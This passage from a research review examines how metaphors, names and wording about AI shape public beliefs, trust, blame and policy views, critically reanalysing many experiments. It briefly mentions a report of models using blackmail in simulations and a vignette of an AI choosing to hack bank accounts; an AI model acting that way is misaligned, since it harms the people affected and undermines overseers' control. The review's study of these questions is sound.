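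Overall, the videos changed what people believed about LLMs more than what they did with an LLM's answers. The task may partly explain this, since nothing was at stake and participants could see Theta's actual response, which is better evidence than a video about LLMs in general. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for chatbots that side with the user. Labels changed how participants perceived the chatbot, but not its influence on whether they thought they had been in the right and whether they thought they should apologise.

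Using an LLM's answers also seemed to weaken the videos' effect on beliefs. In the companion group, participants who rated LLMs after working with Theta gave cognitive capacities an average of 5.41, compared with 5.83 among those who had not yet done so. The tool group showed a similar drop, from 5.33 to 4.79. These comparisons were exploratory, and ratings did not clearly drop across all four groups together, but eight responses from a faulty chatbot could plausibly have weakened the impression left by a five-minute video. Outside the laboratory, people hear the same descriptions many times from companies, journalists and friends. An experiment with one video cannot show whether repeated exposure strengthens the effect or whether experience with LLMs cancels it.

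Beliefs also changed between the two studies for reasons other than the researchers' intervention. Across all groups, ratings of LLMs' cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, while ratings of emotional capacities stayed about the same. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. However, the researchers screened the first sample by knowledge of AI and the second by use of LLMs, so the samples differed somewhat.

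### Descriptions that people read before a conversation

A description may affect people's behaviour more when it is about the system they are about to use. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. They told participants that a travel-booking chatbot was "modeled after" a trained professional, a shrewd executive, an inexperienced teenager or a toddler, and gave a control group no metaphor. In an earlier survey, other people had rated the professional and the executive as competent, and the professional and the toddler as warm. The "chatbot" was really a human worker who did not know which metaphor the participant had read, so the quality of the service did not depend on the metaphor.

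Before the conversation, the 140 participants in the main experiment expected the chatbots described as a professional or an executive to be more usable than those described as a teenager or a toddler (3.10 out of 5 against 2.41). Afterwards, they rated the supposed teenager and toddler as more usable, at 4.02 against 3.58. They were also more willing to go on using these "less competent" chatbots (4.25 against 3.42, a d of about 0.7). Khadpe and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect, in which people judged the same service against different expectations. Warmth worked differently, and participants were more willing to cooperate with a chatbot that had a warm metaphor.

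In another of their experiments, people read a metaphor without using the chatbot, and were then more eager to try the versions described as competent and warm. An impressive metaphor therefore attracted people at first but made them think less of the product once they had tried it. Most people will never use an interpretability technique, so if "microscope" or "MRI" raises their expectations too high, they may never have the experience that would correct them.

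In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) changed what people believed about a chatbot's motives rather than its competence. They told participants that a mental health chatbot had no motives, cared about them, or was manipulative. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people took part. Of those told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed it, compared with 44% of those told that it was manipulative. People apparently accept some descriptions more readily than others.

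Participants who expected a caring chatbot rated its advice more highly and wrote to it more positively. The chatbot's replies depended on what users wrote, so they became more positive too, and the conversations drifted further apart over time. Half the participants used a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early LLM, and half used a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules. Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What It Says* reports that the expectation effect appeared with GPT-3 but not with ELIZA. In a conversation, a user's belief can help to produce the behaviour that seems to confirm it. The researchers had written Theta's responses in advance, so participants' beliefs could not change them, which may also help to explain why the companion video had so little effect on reliance.

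Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, told participants directly that a chatbot had a mind or that it did not. They recruited 46 passers-by at places such as fairs, shopping venues and a museum, and had each talk for 15 minutes to "Jackie", a character they had created with the companion app Replika. Before the conversation, half read that Jackie thinks, reflects and offers social connection based on a "deep mind and emotion". The other half read that Jackie computes, draws from a database and simulates social functions without a mind or emotion.

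Participants then rated two aspects of Jackie's potential as a companion. The description that said Jackie had a mind raised ratings of "connective coordination", roughly the feeling of being together and in tune. It had no clear effect on ratings of "eudaimonic exchange", which covers feeling inspired or improved by the connection. Even participants who read that Jackie had a deep mind rated its potential for connective coordination below the midpoint of the scale.

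With 23 people per group, this experiment could reliably detect only effects with a d above 0.8. The observed effect on connective coordination was about 0.6, with a margin of error of nearly 0.6, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. It is also unclear how many participants accepted the description they read. At the end, 12 of the 23 people who had read that Jackie has a mind chose to describe it as a warm, empathetic entity (some also chose to describe it as a program), compared with 6 of the 23 who had read that it has none. This difference narrowly misses statistical significance. As with crime, prior beliefs also mattered, since participants' ratings of Jackie were clearly related to what they already thought about AI's mental capacities.

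### Who gets the credit and the blame

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, tested whether describing AI as a tool leads people to hold its user responsible for what it does. They used the example of a portrait that Christie's sold for $432,500 in 2018 after announcing that an artificial intelligence had created it. About 320 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online work, read about a similar artwork. One version described the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and the other as an artist acting by itself.

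Participants who read the agent version held the human artist who used the AI less responsible, and held the AI and the technologist who had created its learning algorithm more responsible. These effects were between small and medium (d of about 0.3 to 0.4, calculated from the published test results). The effects were larger when participants divided $400,000 in prize money or fines among the humans involved. The artist's share fell (d of about 0.6) and the technologist's rose (d of about 0.5).

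Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the agent version used more human language about the AI than the tool version and had the AI do more by itself. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied what the AI did. Their participants, recruited through Prolific, read about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts, then rated how much blame each party deserved from 0 to 100.

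| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Participants shifted blame to the AI once it had chosen the method, and letting it choose the goal as well made almost no difference. But they still blamed the AI less than a human for the same choice. In a version with the roles swapped, where an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack, the human received about 94 points for blame, compared with 74 for an AI that had made that choice. If "agent" leads readers to assume that a system chooses its own methods, the word should also shift blame to the system.

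Carro and Lagnado also added a developer who had failed to run safety tests before releasing the AI. Participants rated the developer and the AI as causing the harm about equally. Adding the developer lowered ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. In another version, the researchers divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a component that carried it out, and blame for a user who had only asked for money dropped from 50 to 28. This comparison is less reliable because the two versions went to groups recruited separately, but it raises the possibility that describing a system's internal parts, as interpretability reports do, makes the people involved seem less responsible.

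Designers and developers interviewed for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) similarly reported that treating an LLM as a teammate made it harder to justify decisions and to establish who was responsible for errors. One researcher said that "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Some avoided capable systems for this reason, but they were comfortable with a "teammate" for brainstorming, where nobody had to take responsibility for the result.

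### From beliefs to policy

Most of these experiments measure only beliefs, trust or blame. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) also asked about bans on advanced AI. In four preregistered experiments with 2,702 people, they described an invented assistant called Corion as autonomous, sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. In the autonomous version, for example, Corion could turn itself on and had decided to stop doing calculations and read about the wind. In the sentient version, it had felt intense pleasure from a cool breeze.

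The first two experiments each varied one trait. The table shows the effect sizes, with positive numbers meaning that the trait raised the rating.

| Outcome | Autonomous or not (254 people) | Sentient or not (256 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Corion has a mind | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| Considerations of fairness apply to AI | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| AI may be harmful | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

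The very large effects in the first row partly reflect reading comprehension, since participants had just read a list of Corion's mental abilities. The effects were smaller for questions about AI in general, and smaller still for questions about the law. Across all four experiments, describing Corion as autonomous had no effect on support for bans, and describing it as sentient had inconsistent effects. With about 127 people per group, the margin of error on the 0.12 is about 0.25, so the first experiment alone could not rule out a modest effect in the predicted direction.

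These participants also differed from the electorate. Pauketat and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, and on average they described themselves as somewhat liberal. The experiment did not include party loyalties or organised campaigns, which affect real votes on AI.

The choice of policies may also have affected the results. One of the three proposals that participants rated was a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", which has little to do with whether an office assistant can turn itself on. People who read about an AI acting on its own tend to blame its developers more and its users less, so a question about whether developers or users should pay for the damage would have been more closely related to the description.

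## Experiments that change only the wording: labels and human-like verbs

Chen and colleagues' videos differed in facts and pictures as well as metaphors. Other researchers have kept the facts the same and changed only a name, a verb or a pronoun. These experiments are closer to a journalist's choice between writing that a model "thinks" and that it "processes".

### Names for the same system

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) compared ten names researchers use for software that makes decisions or helps people make them. The names included "algorithm", "computer program", "robot", "sophisticated statistical model" and "artificial intelligence". Each of the 397 participants, most of them from the United Kingdom, saw one name with no further description and rated six properties of the thing it named.

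The name affected all six ratings. It accounted for 44% of the variation in perceived familiarity, 36% in tangibility, 18% in competence, 14% each in human-likeness and controllability, and 11% in complexity. Participants rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the alternatives, more competent than an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model", and harder to control than a "computer program". Some of these differences arise because the terms refer to different things. A computer is a physical object and an algorithm is not, so people would rate them differently even if neither name misled anyone.

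The same participants also judged whether the software would be worse or better than a human at 13 tasks. Their ratings varied greatly by task but not significantly by name. They expected software to beat humans at predicting the weather but to do much worse at diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that a comparison with humans may lead people to treat every name as "not a human".

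In their second experiment, 622 people read a short story in which a system either assigned a factory worker to check a machine part or evaluated a call-centre worker from recordings of his calls. The researchers used six of the names for the system, and some participants read about a human manager instead. For the call-centre evaluation, people trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence", and they considered the algorithm and the statistical model fairer. A longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just (free of bias, for example) showed no effect of the name.

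People therefore saw "artificial intelligence" as more capable than an "algorithm" but trusted it less. Similarly, the companion video led people to attribute more mental capacity to LLMs without trusting them more. No name was rated best for every task. "Sophisticated statistical model" received the highest trust and fairness ratings when the system evaluated workers and the lowest when it assigned them to tasks.

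The task again affected trust more than the name did. Depending on the name, average trust ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 out of 7 for evaluating workers and from 4.60 to 5.28 for assigning them. Some of the spread within each task is also noise. With about 44 people per group, the highest and lowest of six group averages would typically differ by about 0.4 standard deviations, or perhaps 0.6 points, even if names had no effect. That is close to the whole spread for assigning workers and half the spread for evaluating them.

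Langer and colleagues borrowed the stories from an earlier study, which had found no significant difference in trust between a manager and an "algorithm" that assigned work. They also found no significant difference when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but with the other four names, including "algorithm", people trusted it significantly less than the manager. A researcher's choice of word could decide whether a finding appears to replicate. Langer and colleagues also speculate that the European Commission's "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI" might have attracted less public attention if they had been titled "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Computer Programs", but they did not test this.

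All of these results rely on self-reports. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, also measured whether people followed a system's advice. Their measure, the weight of advice, is how far a person moves from their first guess towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who first guesses that a share will cost $100, is advised $120 and settles on $110 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

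In the larger of two preregistered studies by Chacon and colleagues, 568 people received advice under one of several names, on either stock prices or romantic attraction. On both topics, they preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and followed its advice more closely. The videos about LLMs, by contrast, had no clear effect on how often people agreed with the fictitious model Theta. One possible reason is that Chacon and colleagues attached the name to the advice itself, whereas the videos were about LLMs in general. The two names may also convey different information. Many people have seen a chatbot make mistakes, and they may assume that an "algorithm" is software built for the task. If so, it is reasonable for them to follow the algorithm more closely when they know nothing else about the system.

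### Human-like descriptions and the word "I"

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested wording in product descriptions, which tell people what a system does as well as its name. The researchers invented eight pairs of similar products, such as two legal advisers and two personal assistants, and wrote two short descriptions of each product, one in human-like language and one that avoided it. The 954 participants, mostly from South Africa and the United Kingdom, always saw one product of a pair described in human-like language and the other in plain language. They answered one or both of two questions: which product they would trust more for their own use, and which would give its users better output.

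Human-like language made almost no difference overall. Participants chose the product with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices about personal trust (51.0%) and in 2,529 of 4,968 choices about output (50.9%). Assuming every choice is independent, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a large average effect is very unlikely.

Human-like language may still help or harm particular products. Five of the 32 comparisons for single pairs of products were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce one or two. In both rounds of the study, participants trusted personal assistants more with human-like descriptions, though the kind of human-like language differed between rounds. For drones, participants clearly trusted those with plain descriptions more in the first round but split almost evenly in the second.

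Inie and colleagues tested four kinds of human-like language, including biological metaphors such as "neurons" and "synapses". Their published counts for personal trust, added together, show that participants chose the product with the biological description 48% of the time, with a margin of error of about three points. The researchers suspect that such metaphors can seem contrived and arouse mistrust, but 48% is too close to 50% to support this.

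Participants' comments show how hard it is to write a neutral version. One plain description used "weighted networks" in place of "neural networks", and a participant chose that product on the grounds that it "doesn't use neural networks" and was therefore probably more accurate. Others took "automatic pattern matching" to be an alternative to AI. The plain wording misled these participants in a way that the human-like wording would not have. The design is also limited because participants had to choose one product from each pair, and a forced choice cannot show whether people trust either one. Several explained that they had picked the lesser of two evils.

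In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults use a simulated LLM that referred to itself as either "I" or "the system". Using "I" led people to rate the LLM's information as more accurate and less risky, but only in one of the contexts tested. Adding a voice to the text had a broader effect, making the LLM seem more human-like and its information more accurate.

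A later paper, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), compares the responses of 1,530 adults from four generations. Again, the voice had a consistent effect and "I" had no general effect. Participants aged 18 to 26 found the system less human-like and trusted it less than older participants did, but neither the pronoun nor the voice affected one generation more than another. A pronoun is easier to overlook than a voice, especially for people used to chatbots that call themselves "I".

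### The same articles with and without human-like language

Most people come across descriptions of AI in articles, and critics worry about the effect on public debate as well as on sales. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) makes the common argument that human-like language encourages people to trust AI too much and distracts from developers' responsibility. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested much of this argument in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*.

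The researchers took seven to eight pages of excerpts about either LLMs or recommendation systems (the software that suggests films or products) from published texts, including a news feature, a company's announcement and explanatory web pages. They then edited each set into two versions with the same content. The more human-like version used verbs associated with people and described the AI as the one acting, while the other used more mechanical verbs or presented the AI as something people use. For example, "AI is crafting content" became "AI is being used to produce content". In the more human-like version of the news feature, nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Models that suddenly learned arithmetic had an "epiphany" in the more human-like version, whereas the other said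 that their accuracy suddenly improved.

The participants were Americans without a background in computer science, recruited through Prolific between January and May 2026. Each answered questions before and after reading one set of texts. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether it will replace doctors, teachers and other workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers calculated 13 outcomes from the answers. They excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine questions about the texts correctly, which left 815 people.

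A null result could mean that half an hour is too short to change anyone's mind. To check this, a fifth group of 97 people read unedited texts about the dangers of AI, including an article on Geoffrey Hinton's warnings after he left Google and an Anthropic report on models that used blackmail in simulations.

The table gives the average change on three of the outcomes, in points on a five-point scale. A positive number means a better opinion of AI's effect on society, more confidence in testing or more worry about losing control.

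| Outcome | LLMs, human-like | LLMs, plain | Recommendation systems, human-like | Recommendation systems, plain | Dangers of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| Safety testing works | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
| Humans may lose control | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.14 |

Human-like language made no significant difference to any of the 13 outcomes, for either technology. The texts about dangers clearly worsened people's opinion of AI's effect on society and reduced their confidence in safety testing, but did not clearly affect their views on who is responsible for harm or whether AI will replace workers.

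Worry about losing control (the last row of the table) fell in every group, but the researchers asked about more extreme possibilities the second time, such as being unable to turn AI off. So comparing the groups is more informative than looking at the change within each one. Worry fell least among people who had read about dangers, which suggests that those texts raised it relative to the others. However, Hou and colleagues class this outcome as inconclusive because they tested only the change within that group.

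Asking people for their ratings before they read the texts also prevented a false positive. After reading, the group whose texts described LLMs in human-like terms rated AI's effect on society 0.36 points higher than the group with plain texts. The gap had been just as large before reading, so it was not evidence that the language had an effect.

Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation in their own words, before and after reading. The researchers found no good evidence that reading a lot of human-like language led people to use more of it themselves. People who had read about dangers used somewhat more human-like language afterwards. The paper calls the evidence for this strong, but it falls short of the researchers' own threshold.

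### How small an effect the study could have missed

Besides reporting a lack of significance, Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses, here that the language has no effect and that it has some effect. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes, by factors of about 4 to 9. The result for the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

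These numbers depend on how large an effect the researchers assumed "some effect" would be. For questions on a five-point scale, they assumed that a real effect would typically be around half a point, which is more than the texts about dangers produced. The data count strongly against effects of that size but hardly distinguish between no effect and one of 0.05 points. When the researchers assumed effects half as large, the number of outcomes that favoured no effect for LLMs fell from seven to two.

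Lehr's rule gives a more direct answer. In total, 366 people read human-like texts and 352 read plain ones. For groups of about 359, the smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection is

d = 4/√359 ≈ 0.21

For LLMs alone, with about 168 people per group, the smallest effect the study was likely to detect is d = 0.31. Here d is measured against the spread of individual changes between the two questionnaires. The study was therefore likely to detect anything larger than a "small" effect but could easily have missed an effect of 0.1.

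Estimates are more precise for some outcomes. People's answers about AI's effect on society were fairly stable, and the published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.1 points on the difference between human-like and plain language. Any effect of wording on those answers is therefore probably less than half the 0.40-point drop among people who read about dangers.

Effects this small are consistent with earlier research on metaphor. In the studies that Brugman and colleagues pooled, metaphorical wording had an average effect of 0.27 on beliefs but only 0.03 on attitudes. Hou and colleagues had enough participants to detect an effect of 0.27 but not one of 0.03. They would have needed about 10,000 people per group to detect an effect of 0.04, the average across all outcomes in those wording studies.

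### Why the companion video had an effect and the verbs did not

The companion video raised ratings of LLMs' mental capacities by about 0.4 standard deviations. Hou and colleagues would almost certainly have detected an effect that large, so sample size does not explain the two studies' different results.

A more likely explanation is that the video's narrator stated outright that LLMs are social beings, whereas the articles only used words like "think" and "learn" in passing. Readers can take such verbs as ordinary ways of talking about software, just as they wouldn't conclude from "the printer wants more paper" that printers have desires. This fits the "career of metaphor" theory, according to which people stop working through the comparison behind a metaphor once it is familiar. Readers may also supply human-like verbs themselves. Nearly nine in ten of the participants had used a chatbot,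 and someone who already thinks of it as "answering" may not notice that an article describes it as "outputting" text.

Length of exposure does not explain the difference, because the shorter exposure had the larger effect. The companion video lasted less than five minutes, while participants in the article study read seven to eight pages and took 38 minutes on average to complete the study. But nearly all of the video presented LLMs as companions, while the human-like verbs were scattered through pages of information that both groups received. Langer and colleagues expect a name to matter most when people know nothing else about a system, and less once they learn, for example, how accurate it is. That would also explain why a single word affected people in the experiments on names while hundreds of edited phrases had no visible effect in the articles.

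The studies also asked different questions. Chen and colleagues asked whether LLMs can think, intend or feel, the abilities that the idea of a companion most directly implies. Hou and colleagues asked about jobs, testing, responsibility and society, but not about whether AI has a mind, so human-like verbs may have changed beliefs about AI's mind without affecting anything they measured. In experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, the effects were similarly weaker on support for bans than on beliefs about an assistant's mind. An experiment that combined edited verbs and explicit claims, and asked both sets of questions, could separate these explanations.

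The results on responsibility are harder to reconcile. Epstein and colleagues found that describing an AI as an artist instead of a tool shifted responsibility away from its user. Hou and colleagues tested human-like language in articles about AI and found evidence against an effect on how people ranked the responsibility of the user, the developer and the AI. Epstein's participants judged the system they had read about, and the artist version of the story also had it do more by itself. Hou's participants judged new cases that were worded identically for everyone, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. The worry that human-like language shields developers from blame is therefore better supported for accounts of a particular incident than for general articles about AI.

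Hou and colleagues stress that they tested only the immediate effect of one reading session. They leave open whether human-like language changes opinions gradually with continued exposure, and note that even a small effect could matter when millions of people read the same coverage. To measure a gradual effect, researchers would have to vary the wording of what people read over weeks or months, and they would need thousands of participants to detect effects this small.

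## National surveys: frames tested and metaphors people volunteer

National surveys have samples large enough to detect small effects of wording, and some include direct questions about whether the government should fund, regulate or ban AI. In some surveys, researchers randomly assigned people to read a message before answering. In another, researchers asked thousands of Americans for their own metaphors, which shows how people already describe AI but not how those descriptions affect their opinions.

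### Progress, Pandora's box and pictures of robots

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested two messages common in news coverage, using a nationally representative survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some participants read a "social progress" message, that AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". Others read a "Pandora's box" message, that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Another group read both, and a control group read neither. Participants then rated their support for developing AI, for public funding of AI research and for banning AI altogether. The researchers averaged the three ratings after reversing the one about a ban.

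The researchers call the message "Pandora's box", but the text people read did not mention a box or any other metaphor, so this tests emphasis framing in general.

| Message | Average support for AI (0 to 4) | d compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 | 0.10 |
| Both messages | 2.55 | 0.06 |
| No message | 2.50 | |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 | −0.10 |

People who read about progress were significantly more supportive than people who read about danger. The paper gives a d of 0.17 for this gap, a little less than its published averages imply. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no message, but each message could still have a small effect on its own. An effect of 0.10 in each direction is close to the average of 0.11 that Brugman and colleagues found for metaphors in politics. With about 480 people per group, the study had roughly a one-in-three chance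 of detecting an effect that small, and less after the researchers raised the threshold for significance to allow for several comparisons.

The control group was not neutral, because everyone first read a definition of AI that mentioned "computers being able to think for themselves", the kind of humanizing language that critics worry about.

Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures beside the text. Participants saw an Amazon Echo Dot with the Siri logo, two mildly human-like personal robots, menacing AIs from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or no picture. The pictures made no significant difference on average, but they changed the effect of the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the voice assistants with the progress message, and lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains with the Pandora's box message. The difference between these two groups was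 nearly 0.6 standard deviations (d).

That figure probably overstates the effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups with about 120 people in each. If neither text nor pictures mattered, chance would still typically spread 16 such averages over about 0.3 points, compared with the 0.48 that the researchers observed. On the other hand, the extremes were the two combinations in which picture and text matched most obviously. The researchers suggest that people who know little about AI may be unsure what a picture implies until a text tells them. (Experiments on brain images ask something else, namely whether a picture makes an explanation more convincing.)

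### Messages about particular harms and benefits

The progress message promised solutions to "many of the world's problems" without specifying any. Bingaman and colleagues think naming specific risks and benefits might have had more effect, as research on nanotechnology suggests.

A later preregistered experiment on AI and the environment is consistent with this. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) presented AI's environmental impact as positive or negative to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. The positive message made people more optimistic about that impact, reduced their support for regulation, and increased their support for subsidies to adopt technology that uses AI.

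People who read the positive message were more likely to want the subsidies, which is unsurprising because the message gave a reason for them. By contrast, Pauketat and colleagues' description of an autonomous assistant had little to do with bans on advanced AI and did not affect support for them. A message seems more likely to change policy preferences when it bears directly on the policy.

Which danger a message describes may matter too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about different AI risks with 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk (human extinction) had the least, in every demographic group. The Pandora's box message ended with extinction, so a message about children might have lowered support for AI further. But the messages in this test described different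 harms, so the ranking is not evidence about metaphor.

Public opinion has also changed since Bingaman and colleagues ran their survey. According to *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Delaware report on a national survey from the same days in March 2020, most Americans supported the development of AI and few wanted a ban, although a majority already favoured regulation. In 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. 41% of people with jobs were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. If settled opinions are harder to move, as the crime experiments tentatively suggest, the same two messages might have less effect today than in 2020.

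### Metaphors written for advocates

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes closer to testing metaphors themselves. FrameWorks is a non-profit think tank that designs messages for advocates. It wanted to find messages that lead people to see AI bias as a social problem and to support regulation, so it counted movement in that direction as success.

The researchers first tried seven metaphors in 50 short interviews. The metaphors compared AI to an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a predictable film plot, a credit score, a rigged game and a saw that cuts a groove. Only the amplifier also appears in the three survey experiments, which had 7,867 participants in total. The surveys added a shredder, an echo and mining.

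Each metaphor came inside a short explanation. In the amplifier text, biased data lead to biased results, and people who act on those results amplify society's existing bias. In the shredder text, AI shreds data and tapes them back together according to an algorithm's rules, so biased rules produce a distorted version of the original. In the echo text, AI's results echo the biases of the society that produced the data. An echo repeats a sound someone else made, so the metaphor suggests that the bias comes from outside the machine. FrameWorks Institute warns that readers could attribute the bias to an individual programmer, when the message is supposed to be about society.

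The FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement gives results for two of these metaphors as differences from a control group that read nothing. The researchers converted agreement to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Text | Statement that people rated | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | AI is unbiased | −3.99 |
| Amplifier | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57 (misses the 5% threshold) |
| Echo | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75 (not significant) |
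| Echo, with a passage about powerful people | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50 |

The echo metaphor had a clear effect only when the text also claimed that powerful people have most of the control and that AI echoes their interests. Participants may have responded to that claim, which they could have understood without the metaphor.

The amplifier results have a similar problem. Participants who read that AI "cannot recognize or correct biased data" had information that the control group lacked, which could explain why fewer of them considered AI unbiased. To isolate the metaphor's effect, the researchers would have needed a control text that gave the same explanation in plain words. In the third survey, they used nearly identical texts for the echo and the amplifier but did not publish a comparison of the two.

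Texts without these metaphors did about as well. Two versions of "garbage in, garbage out", a computing proverb about data quality, changed three beliefs about bias by about 3 to 7 points. Two texts on how people choose the data, design the system and interpret its results reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4 and 6 points.

The supplement gives no standard deviations. If the standard deviation was about 20 points, the amplifier's 4-point difference would be a d of 0.2, and the 6.5-point difference for the echo and power text would be a d of about 0.3. With roughly 225 people in each group, the surveys could reliably detect only effects above a d of 0.27.

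Some of the reported differences could also be false positives. The researchers tested 32 texts on at least five sets of questions each, or at least 160 comparisons with the control group. If no text had any effect, about 8 of these would still be significant at the 5% level, and about 8 more would count as "marginal" under the institute's looser 10% threshold. The supplement reports 12 comparisons, all of which support its recommendations. The largest differences are unlikely to be flukes, but those of 3 or 4 points could be.

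The missing results matter most for policy. The surveys measured support for specific policies, such as independent audits of training data and required permission for using personal data. The researchers published no figures on how any text affected the answers, and none for the shredder, which they do not recommend. In interviews, people who had read about the amplifier suggested more government regulation, training for programmers and media literacy courses. But they had just heard a message about harm and were talking to a researcher who wanted their reaction to it. The published evidence therefore supports an effect on beliefs about bias, but does not show whether the metaphors make anyone want different laws.

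### Calling AI unconscious

The FrameWorks Institute also recommends telling people that AI finds patterns in large amounts of data and "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In interviews and focus groups, this explanation seemed to reassure participants who had feared that AI would take over, and they began to discuss AI as a technology that people control.

The institute warns that people might conclude that a system that runs on data and has no human failings must be objective and free of error. It therefore advises communicators to add that humans are involved throughout and that data can be biased. A description that correctly denies that AI has a mind can still have an unwanted entailment, in this case that AI is objective and error-free, because people associate bias with minds and accuracy with machines.

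The researchers could test this worry with data from the first survey. One group read a plain definition of AI, and another read the same definition plus the statement that AI is not conscious. Both groups then rated whether AI is unbiased and always accurate. The institute has not published that comparison.

The evidence that the definition changes beliefs about consciousness is also thin. It comes mainly from a pilot survey of 250 people who answered the same nine questions before and after reading one of five definitions. Their understanding improved on average, but every participant read a definition, so part of the improvement may come from answering the questions twice. Chen and colleagues did use a control group, and their machine video hardly changed beliefs about AI's mind.

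Most of this research predates the mass use of chatbots. The FrameWorks Institute dates all three surveys to between July 2022 and March 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. (The supplement also describes focus groups from August 2023 as helping to shape the survey texts, which conflicts with those dates.) One text in the third survey introduces ChatGPT as an example of something "becoming more common". People who now use a chatbot every day may react differently to being told what AI is.

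### Metaphors in people's own words

In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked more than 12,000 Americans for their own best metaphor for how AI works. They surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like ..." and gave a reason. The researchers disabled copying and pasting and discarded 276 answers that closely resembled ones written by ChatGPT, which left about 11,800.

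The researchers used a language model to turn each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar numbers. A clustering program then put about 80% of the answers into 50 groups. The researchers read these groups and merged related ones after discussion. For example, they combined answers about stringing ideas together with answers about a chef combining ingredients and called the result "synthesizer". This left 20 groups, and adding leftover answers that were similar enough brought the share of grouped answers to about 90%.

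No metaphor dominated. The most common were a tool and a brain (10% each), a search engine (9%), an assistant and a robot (8% each), and a computer (7%). Only 2% compared AI to a friend, as Chen and colleagues did in their companion video. 1% compared it to a god and 0.5% (57 people) to a thief.

Cheng and colleagues then scored every answer for human-likeness, warmth and competence. For human-likeness, they replaced "AI" with a blank and had a language model estimate how likely different pronouns were to fill it:

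score = log [ P("he" or "she") / P("it") ]

"He is a teacher" is more probable than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" scores above zero, and the researchers counted it as human-like. For warmth, they took the average position of words people associate with warmth, subtracted the average position of those they associate with coldness, and measured how closely each answer aligned with the resulting direction. They did the same for competence. Both scores run from −1 to 1.

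This method can process thousands of answers, but it measures the words people use more than their attitudes. In the paper's own examples, "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" both scored as warm, while "AI is like having a forever friend because they cant get up and leave" scored as cold and incompetent. Such errors may average out over that many answers, but they make any single score unreliable. They may also help explain why every group of metaphors except the thief (competent but cold) scored as both warm and competent on average.

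### How the metaphors changed

Over the study period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth rose by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. People compared AI more often to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer, a search engine or a mirror.

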